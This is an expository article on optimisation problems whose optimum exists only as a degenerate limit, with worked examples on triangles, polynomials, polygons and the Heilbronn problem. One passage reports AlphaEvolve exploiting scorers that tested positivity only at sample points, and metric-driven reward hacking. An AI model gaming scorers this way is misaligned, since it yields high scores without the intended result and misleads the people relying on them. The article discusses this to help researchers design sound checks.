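# Extremal problems whose optimum is approached only in degenerate limits

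## What it means for an optimum not to exist

An extremal problem is to find the object of a given kind with the largest or smallest value of some score. Of all rectangles with perimeter 4, for example, the unit square has the largest area. Some extremal problems have no optimum, even though the scores have a finite bound. For every object there is a slightly better one, and the better ones approach a limit that is not of the given kind, such as a triangle with no area, a polygon with two corners in the same place, or a formula with infinite coefficients. Such problems occur in geometry, the calculus of variations, polynomial optimisation and the algebra behind fast matrix multiplication. Anyone who searches for the best object in one of them, by hand or by computer, will find only objects that score very well but can still be improved.

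### The terms, on one example

Let the score of a triangle with nonzero area be its perimeter divided by its longest side. The other two sides are together longer than the longest side, so every score is above 2. An isosceles triangle with base 1 and a small height h has score 1 + √(1 + 4h²), which is 2.0198 for h = 0.1, 2.0002 for h = 0.01 and 2.000002 for h = 0.001. As h shrinks to 0, the score approaches 2 but never reaches it, so no triangle has the smallest score.

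An *admissible object* is one that meets every condition in the problem. The triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 is admissible, with score 12/5 = 2.4. The *supremum* is the least upper bound of the scores and the *infimum* is the greatest lower bound, whether or not any object has that score. For the triangles, the infimum is 2 and the supremum is 3. A supremum or infimum is *attained* if some admissible object has that score. An attained supremum is a *maximum*, and an attained infimum is a *minimum*. The equilateral triangle scores 3, so the triangle problem has a maximum, but it has no minimum because no admissible triangle scores 2. In *On the Complexity of Testing Attainment of the Optimal Value*, Ahmadi and Zhang (2018) ask when we may replace the "inf" in a problem with a "min".

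An *optimising sequence* is a sequence of admissible objects whose scores converge to the supremum (or infimum), such as the isosceles triangles with h = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001. Every problem with a finite supremum has one, by the definition of a least upper bound, so a search can keep improving whether or not an optimum exists. A *degenerate object* is a limit of admissible objects that has lost a defining feature. At h = 0, for example, the triangle is a line segment with the third corner on it. *Collapse* is the drift of an optimising sequence, or of a search, toward a degenerate object, as happens when h shrinks toward 0.

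A *margin* is a number that measures how far an object is from being degenerate. For triangles, we can use the height divided by the longest side, which is 0.1 for the first triangle in the sequence and 0.001 for the third. The *closure* is the admissible set together with all its limits, including degenerate ones, so here it consists of all triangles plus the flat ones. Every flat triangle has a value of exactly 2, so flat triangles solve the problem over the closure, but not the original problem, which doesn't admit them.

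A *separation constraint* is an added condition that keeps the margin at or above a fixed positive number. For example, if the height must be at least a tenth of the longest side, a minimum of 2.0198 exists, and the isosceles triangle with exactly that height attains it.

### The extreme value theorem and the ways around it

The extreme value theorem, due to Bolzano and Weierstrass, is the basic guarantee that an optimum exists: a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum and minimum. In finite-dimensional space, where finitely many numbers describe each object, *compact* means closed and bounded. A set is bounded if every coordinate stays within a fixed range, and closed if it contains the limits of all its convergent sequences.

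The proof uses each hypothesis once. Since the set is bounded, any optimising sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point. That point is admissible because the set is closed. Since the score is continuous, the score at that point is the limit of the scores along the subsequence, which is the supremum. This also shows that the supremum is finite, because the limit point has a finite score. Without any one of these hypotheses, the optimum can fail to exist in a way specific to that hypothesis.

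In the triangle problem, the set of allowed triangles isn't closed. If we fix the longest side at 1, the set is bounded and the score is continuous, but the condition "nonzero area" excludes the flat triangles, which the optimising sequence approaches. Conditions such as "distinct", "nonzero", "strictly convex" and "not all on one line" also exclude part of the boundary. For example, the distance between two distinct points of the interval from 0 to 1 has infimum 0, which only a pair of equal points would reach.

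On an unbounded set, an optimising sequence can escape to infinity. The standard example is minimising 1/x over the positive numbers. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, lists this problem as having an optimal value of 0 and no optimal point.

The third way an optimum can fail to exist is through a jump in the score. Suppose we maximise the fractional part of x, the part after the decimal point, over the closed interval from 0 to 1. Every x below 1 scores x, but x = 1 scores 0. The supremum is 1, and no point attains it, although the set is compact. The same problem arises if we try to exclude degenerate objects by giving them a very low score. The set is then closed, but the score jumps down at those objects, so there is still no optimum. Only downward jumps cause this failure when maximising; the score can jump upward at the limit without endangering the maximum.

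These hypotheses are sufficient but not necessary. The function x log x on the positive numbers has a minimum, −1/e, at x = 1/e, even though its domain is neither closed nor bounded. A strict inequality in a problem is a reason to check what happens near the boundary, but it doesn't prove that no optimum exists.

When the admissible objects are functions or curves, finitely many numbers no longer describe them, and closed and bounded sets need not be compact. Riemann and others knew that a certain energy integral had a greatest lower bound, and Riemann assumed that some function attained it. In 1870 Weierstrass published a related integral for which the corresponding step fails. The problem is to minimise the integral of (xφ′(x))² over smooth functions φ on the interval from −1 to 1, with φ(−1) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. A function that stays at 0, climbs in a straight line between −δ and δ and then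 stays at 1 has the value δ/6, and rounding off its corners can change that value by as little as we like. So the infimum is 0. But a value of 0 would need φ′ to vanish everywhere, and then φ could not rise from 0 to 1. As δ shrinks, the functions approach a step function, which is not continuous. Weierstrass's example refuted Riemann's reasoning but not the result he had wanted to prove.

### A polynomial with an infimum and no minimum

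The function f(y, z) = y² + (yz − 1)² is continuous and unconstrained over the real numbers, but it has no minimum. As a sum of two squares, f is never negative, and it could be 0 only if y = 0 and yz = 1, which is impossible, so f is always positive. When z = 1/y, the second square is 0 and f = y². The value is 0.01 at y = 0.1 and z = 10, and 0.0001 at y = 0.01 and z = 100. The infimum is therefore 0, and no point attains it. Schweighofer, in *Global optimization of polynomials using gradient tentacles and sums of squares*, calls this perhaps the simplest polynomial that is bounded below and has no minimum. Ahmadi and Zhang build on it to show that testing whether an infimum is attained is computationally hard in general.

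The minimum does not exist because the domain is unbounded. For a fixed z, the best choice of y is z/(1 + z²), which gives the value 1/(1 + z²). If we restrict z to the range from −10 to 10, there is a minimum of 1/101, at the ends of the range. If we widen the range to run from −100 to 100, the minimum drops to 1/10001, again at the ends. A best point that always lies on an artificial boundary, and moves when the boundary moves, is a typical sign of this kind of problem.

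We can also view this failure as a missing boundary point. If we write w for the product yz, the score becomes y² + (w − 1)². Its minimum would be at y = 0, w = 1, but w must be 0 when y = 0, so that point is unavailable, although every point with y ≠ 0 is available. The choice of coordinates alone can therefore determine whether points approaching an optimum go to infinity or converge to a missing point.

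The theorem extends to unbounded closed sets if the function to be minimised is *coercive*, meaning that it tends to infinity whenever its argument does. A continuous coercive function attains its infimum on any nonempty closed set, because the points of the set where its value is at most a given level form a compact set, and it is enough to minimise over one such set that is nonempty. The polynomial x⁴ + y² is coercive, but f is not, since its value falls to 0 as the argument tends to infinity along z = 1/y.

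The lack of a minimum also makes numerical work unreliable. Adding a small term εz² to f makes it coercive, with a minimum of 2√ε − ε for small ε. When ε is one millionth, the minimum is about 0.002, roughly two thousand times ε. Subtracting the term instead makes f unbounded below. Schweighofer encountered this sensitivity with a method that computes lower bounds for the infimum of a polynomial. In exact arithmetic, each bound for f would be 0. The computer returned 0.0016, 0.0727 and 0.1317 at successive levels of the method, so the results got worse at higher levels, and none is a valid lower bound. He attributes this to small errors in the coefficients, which can shift an unattained infimum by a large amount.

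A method that assumes a minimum exists can fail even in exact arithmetic. The textbook method is to find the points where all the first derivatives are zero and compare the values there. For f, the only such point is the origin, where the value is 1, and it is not even a local minimum (at y = z = 0.5 the value is already 0.8125). In *Minimizing Polynomials via Sum of Squares over the Gradient Ideal*, Nie, Demmel and Sturmfels develop a powerful version of this method and note that it gives 1 for this polynomial, written with different variables, although the infimum is 0.

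### Three different troubles that look similar

An unattained optimum is most easily confused with a score that has no finite bound. On the positive numbers, −log x falls below every level as x grows, so there is no finite value to approach. The function x³ − 3x has no lower bound either, though a local search may well settle at x = 1, where the value is −2 and every nearby value is higher. A separate set of course notes, also titled *Convex Optimization*, treats unboundedness as a sign that something is wrong with the formulation. An unattained infimum is a milder problem because the score still has a finite greatest lower bound. For the triangle score that bound is 2, although no triangle attains it.

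Other problems have an optimum that is hard to find. Place n distinct points in the plane so that the largest distance between any two, divided by the smallest, is as low as possible. Merging two points while the others stay apart makes this ratio grow without bound, because the smallest distance is in the denominator. If we scale the smallest distance to 1 and keep only arrangements at least as good as some known one, we can restrict the search to a compact set, so a best arrangement exists for every n. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report exact values for up to 8 points and only numerical candidates for 9 to 30. They lowered the record for 16 points to about 3.59 with AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for mathematical constructions. Because records can keep falling even when an optimum exists, they are weak evidence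 that one is missing. How close the record arrangements are to degenerating is more informative. In the new 16-point arrangement, the smallest distance is still more than a quarter of the largest, so no two points are close to merging.

A search can also go wrong because of a faulty *scorer*, the program that gives each candidate a number. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit checks that tested a global condition, such as positivity, only at sample points. Suppose a function must be nonnegative on the interval from 0 to 1, and the scorer checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Then −sin²(10πx) passes, although it is negative everywhere between those points. *MadEvolve* (2026), on the evolution of algorithms for cosmology, likewise reports that badly built metrics readily lead to reward hacking, meaning high scores without the intended result. Better code excludes such candidates,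 which were never admissible, but it does not exclude the thin triangles, which are admissible and correctly scored.

A triangle with base 1 and height 10⁻⁹ has a score slightly above 2, but double-precision arithmetic, which carries about sixteen digits, rounds it to exactly 2. The computer then reports a minimum that doesn't exist, so the *checker*, the program or person that accepts or rejects a final answer, can't rely on the scorer's number alone.

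### Why it matters when AI systems search

According to *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), many working mathematicians now use AI routinely, and one use is searching for constructions. In AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch, a language model rewrites short programs that produce candidates, an evaluator scores each program, and the model rewrites the better ones in the next round. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) finds such systems particularly suitable for problems with a well-defined scoring function. But a function can be well defined and still have no optimum, as the triangles show.

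*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) recommends treating the harness, the fixed code around the evolving program, as part of the mathematics. The harness determines which outputs count as meaningless, and changing it changes the meaning of the experiment. A person who reads "polygon" assumes without noticing that the corners are distinct and reasonably far apart, but the harness enforces only the conditions someone has coded. Without a condition on the spacing of the corners, the search in the problem above will favor a needle-thin triangle over an ordinary one because it scores better.

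Georgiev and colleagues added conditions against near-degenerate configurations to several problems. When they looked for point sets without large convex polygons, they gave a score of minus infinity to any set with two points too close together or three points spanning too small a triangle. For cylinders that all touch one another, they required the contacts to lie inside a bounded cube, because numerical errors could otherwise produce false solutions with nearly parallel cylinders. In a problem about polygons, they included a penalty for short sides in the score.

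## A complete small case: distances between the vertices of a polygon

Define the score of a convex polygon with n corners and perimeter 1 as the sum of the distances between all pairs of corners. A polygon is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The corners must also be distinct, with no three on a line. The score counts the sides, which total 1, and the diagonals, which join corners that are not neighbours. A square with perimeter 1 has two diagonals of length 0.354, so it scores 1.707.

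For n > 3, this problem has neither a maximum nor a minimum. The infimum is (n − 1)/2, and the supremum is ⌊n/2⌋⌈n/2⌉/2. These are 1.5 and 2 for n = 4, 2 and 3 for n = 5, and 4.5 and 12.5 for n = 10. For n = 3, both formulas give 1, which is the score of every triangle.

Audet, Hansen and Messine conjectured these bounds in *Extremal Problems for Convex Polygons* (2005), after numerical experiments in which the best polygons came arbitrarily close to a segment of length 1/2 with all the vertices at its two ends. Larcher and Pillichshammer proved the conjecture and, in *An Extremum Problem for Convex Polygons* (2006), extended the upper bound to other functions of the distances.

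The result is older than the conjecture. Radnaasumberel (2024), in *On some extremal problems in discrete geometry and applications of extremal graphs*, points out that Problem 5 of the 1984 International Mathematical Olympiad, which he had proposed, is the same inequality written in terms of the diagonals. Fedor Nazarov, a Soviet contestant, won the competition's only special prize for his solution, according to Ninjbat, Gombodorj and Damba (2019), in *In the Land of Convex Polygons*. Lükő (2013), in *On the mean length of the diagonals of an n-gon*, traces the question back further, to Paul Erdős in the 1960s, and says that he answered it at the time in his own student theses.

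### Both bounds for the pentagon

Let A, B, C, D and E be the vertices of a convex pentagon, in order, and let its perimeter be 1. We need to show that the lengths of its five diagonals add up to more than 1 and less than 2.

For the upper bound, A, B and C form a triangle with nonzero area, so AC is shorter than AB + BC. The same holds for the other diagonals:

- AC < AB + BC
- BD < BC + CD
- CE < CD + DE
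- DA < DE + EA
- EB < EA + AB

Each side appears twice on the right, so adding the five lines shows that the diagonals total less than 2.

The lower bound uses convexity. Take two sides that don't touch, such as AB and CD. Since the pentagon is convex, the diagonals AC and BD cross at some point K. In the triangle ABK, AK + KB is longer than AB, and in the triangle CDK, CK + KD is longer than CD. Adding these gives AC + BD > AB + CD. The pentagon has five such pairs of sides:

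- AC + BD > AB + CD
- BD + CE > BC + DE
- CE + DA > CD + EA
- DA + EB > DE + AB
- EB + AC > EA + BC

Every diagonal appears twice on the left and every side twice on the right, so the diagonals total more than the sides, which is more than 1. AoPS Wiki's *1984 IMO Problems/Problem 5* gives this argument for every n.

For every convex pentagon with perimeter 1, the sum of the distances between all pairs of vertices is strictly between 2 and 3. The regular pentagon has five sides of length 0.2 and five diagonals φ times as long, where φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio, so its sum is 1 + φ ≈ 2.618.

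By the upper bound, a pentagon could score exactly 3 only if AC = AB + BC, which would put B on the segment from A to C, and if the same held for every other corner and its two neighbours. All the corners would then be on one line. A closed path along a line has to turn back at both ends, and a corner where it turns back lies between its neighbours only if it coincides with one of them. A pentagon scoring 3 would therefore have at least two corners at each end of the line it traces.

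### Pentagons that approach 3 and 2

To show that 3 and 2 are the best bounds, we flatten the pentagon onto a line. A flat pentagon with perimeter 1 runs along a segment of length 1/2 and back. Its five corners divide the segment into four gaps, and we compute the score by counting how many of the ten distances cross each gap. The first gap has one corner on its left and four on its right, so 1 × 4 = 4 distances cross it. The second has two on its left and three on its right, so 2 × 3 = 6 distances cross it. By symmetry, 6 distances cross the third gap and 4 cross the fourth.

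The gaps total 1/2, so the score is 6 × 1/2 = 3 if all of that length is in the two inner gaps and 4 × 1/2 = 2 if it is all in the two outer gaps. The general formulas follow because a gap with k corners on one side counts k(n − k) times, which is smallest when k = 1 and largest when k is n/2 rounded down.

If two corners are near the left end and three are near the right end, with neighbouring corners in each cluster ε apart, their positions are 0, ε, 1/2 − 2ε, 1/2 − ε and 1/2. The outer gaps total 2ε and the inner gaps total 1/2 − 2ε, so the score is 4 × 2ε + 6 × (1/2 − 2ε) = 3 − 4ε.

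| ε | Positions of the corners | Score | Smallest distance ÷ largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0, 0.05, 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0, 0.01, 0.48, 0.49, 0.5 | 2.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0, 0.001, 0.498, 0.499, 0.5 | 2.996 | 0.002 |

These flat pentagons are not admissible, because their corners are on a line. But if we bend the line into a shallow arc and rescale the perimeter to 1, we get a genuine convex pentagon. Its score is as close to 3 − 4ε as we like if the arc is shallow enough, so the supremum is 3. The family scores higher than the regular pentagon when ε is below about 0.095.

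Placing one corner at the left end and the other four near the right end, again with gaps of ε, gives a score of 2 + 4ε, which approaches the infimum of 2 as ε goes to 0.

Pentagons can approach 3 without forming clusters of two and three. The two gaps beside the middle corner both count 6 times, so moving that corner along the segment between its neighbors doesn't change the score. Lükő notes this freedom for every odd n. For the minimum, he says that only the arrangement with a single corner at one end is possible when corners may coincide. However, placing three corners at the midpoint and one at each end also gives exactly 2, since both inner gaps are then 0. So two searches that approach the same bound can return pentagons that look quite different.

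### A hill-climbing search from the regular pentagon

A hill-climbing search makes small changes to an object and keeps those that raise the score. The regular pentagon is a natural starting point, and it looks like an optimum at first because, by symmetry, the slope of the score there is zero in every direction. A method that only follows the slope would therefore stay there.

Squashing the regular pentagon doesn't change its score. Each diagonal is parallel to a side and φ times as long, and squashing preserves the ratio between parallel lengths. So the score is still 1 + φ once we rescale the perimeter to 1, however thin the pentagon is.

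Merging corners raises the score. We can lengthen one side from 0.2 to 0.3 while keeping all the angles at 108° and the perimeter at 1, by shortening the two neighbouring sides to 0.119 and lengthening the other two to 0.231. This raises the score to 2.666. When the long side reaches 0.4, its neighbours have shrunk to 0.038 and the score is 2.802. At 0.447 the neighbours shrink to zero, leaving a triangle with two corners merged at each end of its longest side and a score of 2.894. Flattening that triangle raises the score toward 3.

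A search that takes a different route still can't settle on a genuine pentagon, because no convex pentagon is even a local maximum. To see why, take any convex pentagon and change the lengths of its sides slightly, without changing their directions. The five lengths must satisfy two equations for the pentagon to close up and a third to keep the perimeter at 1, which leaves two degrees of freedom. Call the new pentagon P⁺, and let P⁻ be the pentagon with the opposite changes.

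Every diagonal of the original, as a vector, is the average of the corresponding diagonals of P⁺ and P⁻. The average of two vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths, and it is shorter unless they point the same way. If all five pairs of diagonals pointed the same way, P⁺ and P⁻ would have the same shape and perimeter, so they would be identical, which they are not. The original's diagonals therefore total less than the average of the totals for P⁺ and P⁻, so at least one of them scores higher than the original.

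If the search continues in that direction, the score keeps rising and the pentagon stays convex until some side has length zero. Unless a separation constraint keeps the corners apart, only the search's step size, stopping rule and arithmetic precision can stop it. The gains also shrink. At ε = 0.001 the score can rise by only another 0.004, so a search that stops when improvements fall below some tolerance returns a pentagon whose smallest distance depends on that tolerance.

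### More corners, other scores and polygons that aren't convex

Aggarwal's *On Isosceles Triangles and Related Problems in a Convex Polygon* (2010) gives a half-page proof for polygons with more corners. Let u₁ be the sum of the distances between neighbouring corners, u₂ the sum of the distances between corners two steps apart, and so on. Then u₁ = 1, and the triangle inequality gives uₖ < k for every k from 2 up to n/2. An older theorem by Altman shows that these sums increase with the number of steps, so each is at least 1. For n = 7 the score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, so it lies between 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. For even n the last sum counts each diagonal twice, so only half of it enters the score.

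Larcher and Pillichshammer prove the upper bound by grouping the distances into the sides of smaller polygons. For a pentagon, the ten distances are exactly the sides of the quadrilateral ABDE and of the triangles ACD and BCE. All three lie inside the pentagon, and a convex polygon inside another has a smaller perimeter, so each has perimeter less than 1 and the ten distances sum to less than 3.

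Their proof also covers sums of a function f of each distance, provided that f(x)/x is largest at x = 1/2, the greatest possible distance. Squared distances meet this condition. For pentagons, the supremum of their sum is 1.5, again approached as the vertices gather into two clusters, while the regular pentagon gives only 0.724.

Scoring by the square roots of the distances does not qualify. For hexagons, two clusters of three corners score 6.36, three clusters of two at the corners of an equilateral triangle score 6.93, and the regular hexagon scores 7.41. Near zero, a square root is much larger than the distance itself (0.1 for a distance of 0.01), so pulling two merged corners slightly apart adds more to the score than it takes away. Merged corners are therefore never best for this score, so the advantage of collapsing in the original problem depends on the choice of score as well as the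 shape of the admissible set.

Dumitrescu (2018), in *Metric inequalities for polygons*, examines polygons that need not be convex. The upper bound stays the same even if sides may cross. For the pentagon, this is because the proof used only the triangle inequality. The lower bound drops. If the path alternates between two points 1/4 apart, with three corners at one and two at the other, four sides have length 1/4 and one has length 0, so the perimeter is still 1. Six pairs of corners are at different points, so the score is 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, below the 2 that every convex pentagon exceeds.

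Dumitrescu proves a lower bound of n/4 for all polygons, which for pentagons is 1.25, short of 1.5. An inequality that Ninjbat and colleagues use for non-crossing polygons raises the bound to 1.5. Each side is at most the sum of the two diagonals from its ends to the opposite vertex, for example AB ≤ AD + BD. Summing over the five sides counts every diagonal twice, so the diagonals total at least 1/2 and the score is at least 1.5. The argument also holds for pentagons that cross themselves.

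### One word decides whether an optimum exists

Dropping the convexity requirement changed the infimum in the distance problem, but there was still no optimal polygon with distinct vertices. In the problem of finding the longest perimeter of an n-gon that fits in a disc of radius 1, changing a single word can determine whether an optimum exists.

The regular n-gon inscribed in a unit circle has the largest perimeter of any convex n-gon contained in the circle, as Audet and colleagues note. For a pentagon, this perimeter is 10 sin 36° ≈ 5.878, and the vertices are well apart.

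A *simple* polygon can bend inward but does not cross or touch itself. If n is even, simple polygons can approach a perimeter of 2n by running back and forth near a diameter of the disc. For example, a quadrilateral can have two corners on the circle, at angles of δ radians above and below the rightmost point, a third at the leftmost point, and a fourth a distance δ to the right of the third. Visiting the right and left corners alternately gives an arrowhead with perimeter 7.790 for δ = 0.1 and 7.980 for δ = 0.01.

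No quadrilateral with distinct corners has perimeter 8. No side can be longer than 2, so all four sides would have to be diameters. Two diameters that share an endpoint are the same diameter, so two of the corners would coincide. The same argument rules out a perimeter of 2n for every even n, including for polygons whose sides cross.

If n is odd, going back and forth doesn't work, because a closed path can't switch ends an odd number of times. Dumitrescu uses this to prove a sharp bound. We place the longest side of a simple pentagon horizontally and go around the pentagon, noting whether each side runs left or right. Five directions can't alternate all the way around, so two consecutive sides run the same way.

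The longest side has length 2 sin α for some angle α. If this length is at most √3, the perimeter is at most 5√3 ≈ 8.66. If it is greater, Dumitrescu shows that the two consecutive sides total at most 4 cos(α/2). This step relies on the pentagon not crossing itself, which keeps those two sides on one side of the longest one. The other three sides are each at most 2 sin α, so the perimeter is at most 4 cos(α/2) + 6 sin α. This bound reaches its maximum of about 8.977 at α ≈ 77.9°.

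Simple pentagons come arbitrarily close to 8.977 but never reach it. The limit is a triangle with two sides of length 1.555 and a base of length 1.956, and the path covers the base three times. To reach the bound, a pentagon would need its three long sides to lie on top of one another and some of its corners to coincide.

Lángi (2010), in *On the perimeters of simple polygons contained in a plane convex body*, shows that the same kind of collapse occurs when any convex region replaces the disc. For odd n, the supremum is the largest perimeter of a triangle in the region, with the longest side counted n − 2 times. In a unit square, three of the square's corners form the best triangle, so the supremum for pentagons is 3√2 + 2 ≈ 6.243.

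If sides may cross, so that the polygon need not be simple, the pentagon of largest perimeter in the disc is the pentagram, the five-pointed star drawn in one stroke through the corners of a regular pentagon. Its perimeter is 10 cos 18° ≈ 9.511. Its corners are all distinct, and neighbouring points of the star are 1.176 apart.

Dumitrescu's proof at first allows corners to coincide. The possible positions of five points in a closed disc then form a compact set, and the perimeter is continuous, so a longest pentagon exists. Each of its corners must be on the circle, since we could lengthen the perimeter by moving an interior corner outward. Its sides must be equal, since otherwise we could lengthen the perimeter by moving a corner to the midpoint of the arc between its neighbours. A further step rules out paths that reverse direction around the centre. Five equal steps around the circle can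 then close up after one turn, which gives the regular pentagon, or after two, which gives the longer pentagram.

| Pentagons allowed in the disc | Supremum of the perimeter | Attained? | Optimum or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 5.878 | Yes | Regular pentagon |
| Simple | 8.977 | No | Triangle with its base covered three times |
| Crossings allowed | 9.511 | Yes | Pentagram |

The difference between the last two cases persists for larger odd n. According to Dumitrescu's formulas, the supremum for simple polygons stays about 1.17 below 2n, while the maximum with crossings approaches 2n. If a search for simple pentagons returns a perimeter above 8.978, the result must violate a constraint, most likely because the program failed to detect a crossing.

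Published statements of the problem for simple polygons don't always make clear that no optimum exists. The original 2005 question, as Lángi quotes it, was to find the "maximum perimeter" of a simple n-gon with n odd. The abstract of *Simple Polygons of Maximum Perimeter Contained in a Unit Disk* (2007), by Audet, Hansen and Messine, describes the optimal solution for odd n as "arbitrarily close to an isosceles triangle". No single polygon fits that description, so anyone posing the problem to a language model should ask for the supremum and a sequence of polygons that approaches it.

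## Checks to make before any search

We found the supremum in the pentagon problem without a search, by flattening the polygon onto a line. A similar calculation is possible for most problems in which finitely many numbers describe an object, and it often takes less time than writing the scorer. Problems that range over all shapes or all functions need other tools.

### The five steps

1. List every strict condition, such as "distinct", including those that readers take for granted and nobody has written down.
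2. Find the changes that leave the score alone, such as moving, turning or enlarging the whole object, and use them up. For example, put one point at the origin and make the largest distance 1.
3. List the ways in which the object can still degenerate. Replace each strict inequality by an equality, alone and in combination with others, and let every parameter without a bound run to infinity. Typical results are two points that merge, several clusters, or everything on one line.
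4. For each of these, compute the limiting score, meaning the best value that admissible objects can approach on the way there.
5. Compare the best limiting score with the best score of any admissible object you know.

The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong, because the limit can depend on the route. The polynomial y² + (yz − 1)² from the first section falls to 0 along the curve z = 1/y as y approaches 0, but it tends to infinity along every straight line except y = 0, where it is always 1. Someone who tried only straight lines would conclude that the best limiting score is 1. Since the value at y = z = 0.5 is lower than that, they would then wrongly conclude that a minimum exists.

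### What the comparison settles

Suppose we are maximising a continuous score, L is the best limiting score of any degeneration, and S is the best score of any known admissible object. If S is at least L, a maximum exists. To see this, take any optimising sequence. If some subsequence converges to an admissible object, that object attains the supremum. Otherwise the sequence degenerates, so the supremum is at most L, and the known object attains it. The argument works only if the list in step 3 is complete, since a missing degeneration could have a higher limiting score. It also covers the case S = L, although a search may then drift toward a degenerate object that scores just as well.

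If L is infinite, there is no finite supremum, and the problem needs a different score or further constraints.

If L is finite and S is below it, the comparison is inconclusive. Consider two functions on the positive numbers, x²/(x² + 1) and (x² + x)/(x² + 1). Both tend to 0 as x shrinks to 0 and to 1 as x grows, so L = 1 for both. Both are below L at x = 0.5, where they equal 0.2 and 0.6. At x = 2 the second function is 1.2, which exceeds L, so it has a maximum (about 1.207, at x = 1 + √2). The first has no maximum, because its numerator is always smaller than its denominator and so it approaches 1 without reaching it.

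If the comparison is inconclusive, we therefore need either a better object or a proof that every admissible score is below L. For the pentagon, L was 3, the regular pentagon scored 2.618, and the proof used the triangle inequality. Even without a proof, the supremum is at least L. A search can get close to L just by letting the object collapse, so a submitted score below L is no achievement.

### The ratio of the largest to the smallest distance

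Consider the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance among n distinct points in the plane, mentioned in the first section. Moving, turning or enlarging the arrangement doesn't change this ratio, so we can put one point at the origin and make the largest distance 1. No point can then go to infinity, and the arrangement can degenerate only if points merge, which sends the ratio to infinity. Points on a line are not degenerate here. For example, sixteen evenly spaced points on a line have a ratio of 15, which is poor but valid.

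The ratio of the largest to the smallest distance among a fixed number of points, three or more, grows without bound as two points merge while the largest distance stays fixed. The ratio therefore has no maximum. For example, points at 0, ε and 1 on a line have ratio 1/ε when ε is small. A minimum does exist, because every arrangement of distinct points has a finite ratio and so does better than the degenerate limit.

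Fixing the scale matters even in this easy case. Shrinking the whole arrangement to a single point only changes its scale and leaves the ratio the same, so step 2 removes this apparent collapse from the list.

The check also gives a separation constraint. A 4-by-4 grid of 16 points has ratio 3√2 ≈ 4.243, so any arrangement whose smallest distance is less than 1/4.243 ≈ 0.236 of its largest is worse than the grid. A search can exclude all such arrangements without losing the optimum.

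We could instead make the smallest distance 1, so that the ratio becomes the largest distance. Bateman and Erdős posed the problem in that form and settled it for up to seven points, according to *Optimal Configurations for Mordell's Problem* (2026). A regular hexagon and its centre attain the minimum for seven points, which is 2. For eight points, Bezdek and Fodor found the minimum of about 2.247. A regular heptagon and its centre attain it, but the central point can move by a tenth of the side length without changing the ratio, so the optimum exists but is not unique.

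For 16 points, the best squared ratio before AlphaEvolve was 12.890. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 12.889266 in 2025, and *The FM Agent* (2025) reports 12.889230 from another system that evolves programs. Later searches matched this value but didn't lower it. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave three methods a budget of $20 each, and all three ended at 12.88923. One method just asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best result. This agreement doesn't prove that 12.88923 is the minimum, since different methods can stop at the same local optimum.

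*Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) describes an AI-written program that matches the record to the two decimals given, 12.89. The program maximises a number t under the condition that every squared distance lies between t and 1. The upper limit fixes the scale, and the record corresponds to t ≈ 0.0776. Merged points satisfy the condition when t is 0, but that is far below the record, so the program needs no extra constraint to exclude them.

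### The Heilbronn problem

The Heilbronn problem is to place n points in a unit square so that the smallest triangle formed by three of them has the largest possible area. The square fixes the scale and keeps the points bounded, so an arrangement degenerates only when two points merge or three fall on a line. Both produce a triangle of area 0, so the limiting value L is 0. A single arrangement with no three points on a line has a smallest triangle of positive area, which is enough to prove that an optimum exists.

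Erdős gave an arrangement with no three points on a line for every n. It consists of the points (i, i² mod p) for i from 0 to n − 1, where p is a prime that is at least n. For n = p = 7 the points are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 2), (4, 2), (5, 4) and (6, 1). Since no three are on a line and all coordinates are whole numbers, every triangle they form has an area of at least 1/2. Dividing all coordinates by 7 puts the points in the unit square, where the smallest triangle has an area of 1/98 ≈ 0.010. The maximum for seven points is about 0.084, but the existence proof only needs the smallest area to be positive.

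Sudermann-Merx (2026), in *From Global Optimization to Exact Coordinates*, uses this argument and corrects Klaus Roth's 1951 argument that an optimum exists because the region is closed and convex. Those properties don't guarantee an optimum. The whole plane is closed and convex, but enlarging an arrangement tenfold there multiplies every area by 100, so there is no finite supremum.

Knowing that an optimum exists doesn't make it easy to find. Proofs of the best arrangement in the square go up to eight points. *Solving the Heilbronn Triangle Problem using Global Optimization Methods* (2025) extends the computations to nine, and Sudermann-Merx solves ten in under seven hours with a general-purpose solver. The results for nine and ten points hold only within the solver's numerical tolerances. The existence argument also applies to any closed, bounded region with nonzero area. *Heilbronn's Problem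 in the Unit Triangle* (Sudermann-Merx, 2026) computes optima for up to eight points in a triangle. For five and six points, whole families of arrangements are optimal.

Georgiev and colleagues also consider a version without a fixed region, where the score is the area of the smallest triangle divided by the area of the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the points. This score has an extra symmetry. Squashing an arrangement to a thousandth of its height shrinks the areas of every triangle and the hull by the same factor, so the score doesn't change. A search can therefore return points that are almost on a line and have an excellent score. Stretching such an arrangement back gives well-spread points with exactly the same score, even though the original looks collapsed.

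We can remove this freedom by stretching the plane so that the largest triangle with corners among the points becomes equilateral with area 1. Every other point must then lie in the triangle of area 4 whose sides have those three corners as midpoints, since a point outside it would form a triangle of area greater than 1 with two of those corners. So the points stay in a bounded region, the hull has area at least 1, and the remaining degenerate limits all score 0. An optimum therefore exists in this version too. AlphaEvolve raised the record for 14 points to 0.0278 in 2025.

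### A constant that only a flat triangle reaches

What is the largest k such that a² + b² > kc² for every triangle with sides a, b and c? The triangle must have nonzero area, which is a strict condition. Scaling doesn't affect the inequality, so we can set c = 1 and ask how small a² + b² can be. Let d be the distance from the third corner to the midpoint of side c. A short calculation with coordinates gives

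a² + b² = 1/2 + 2d².

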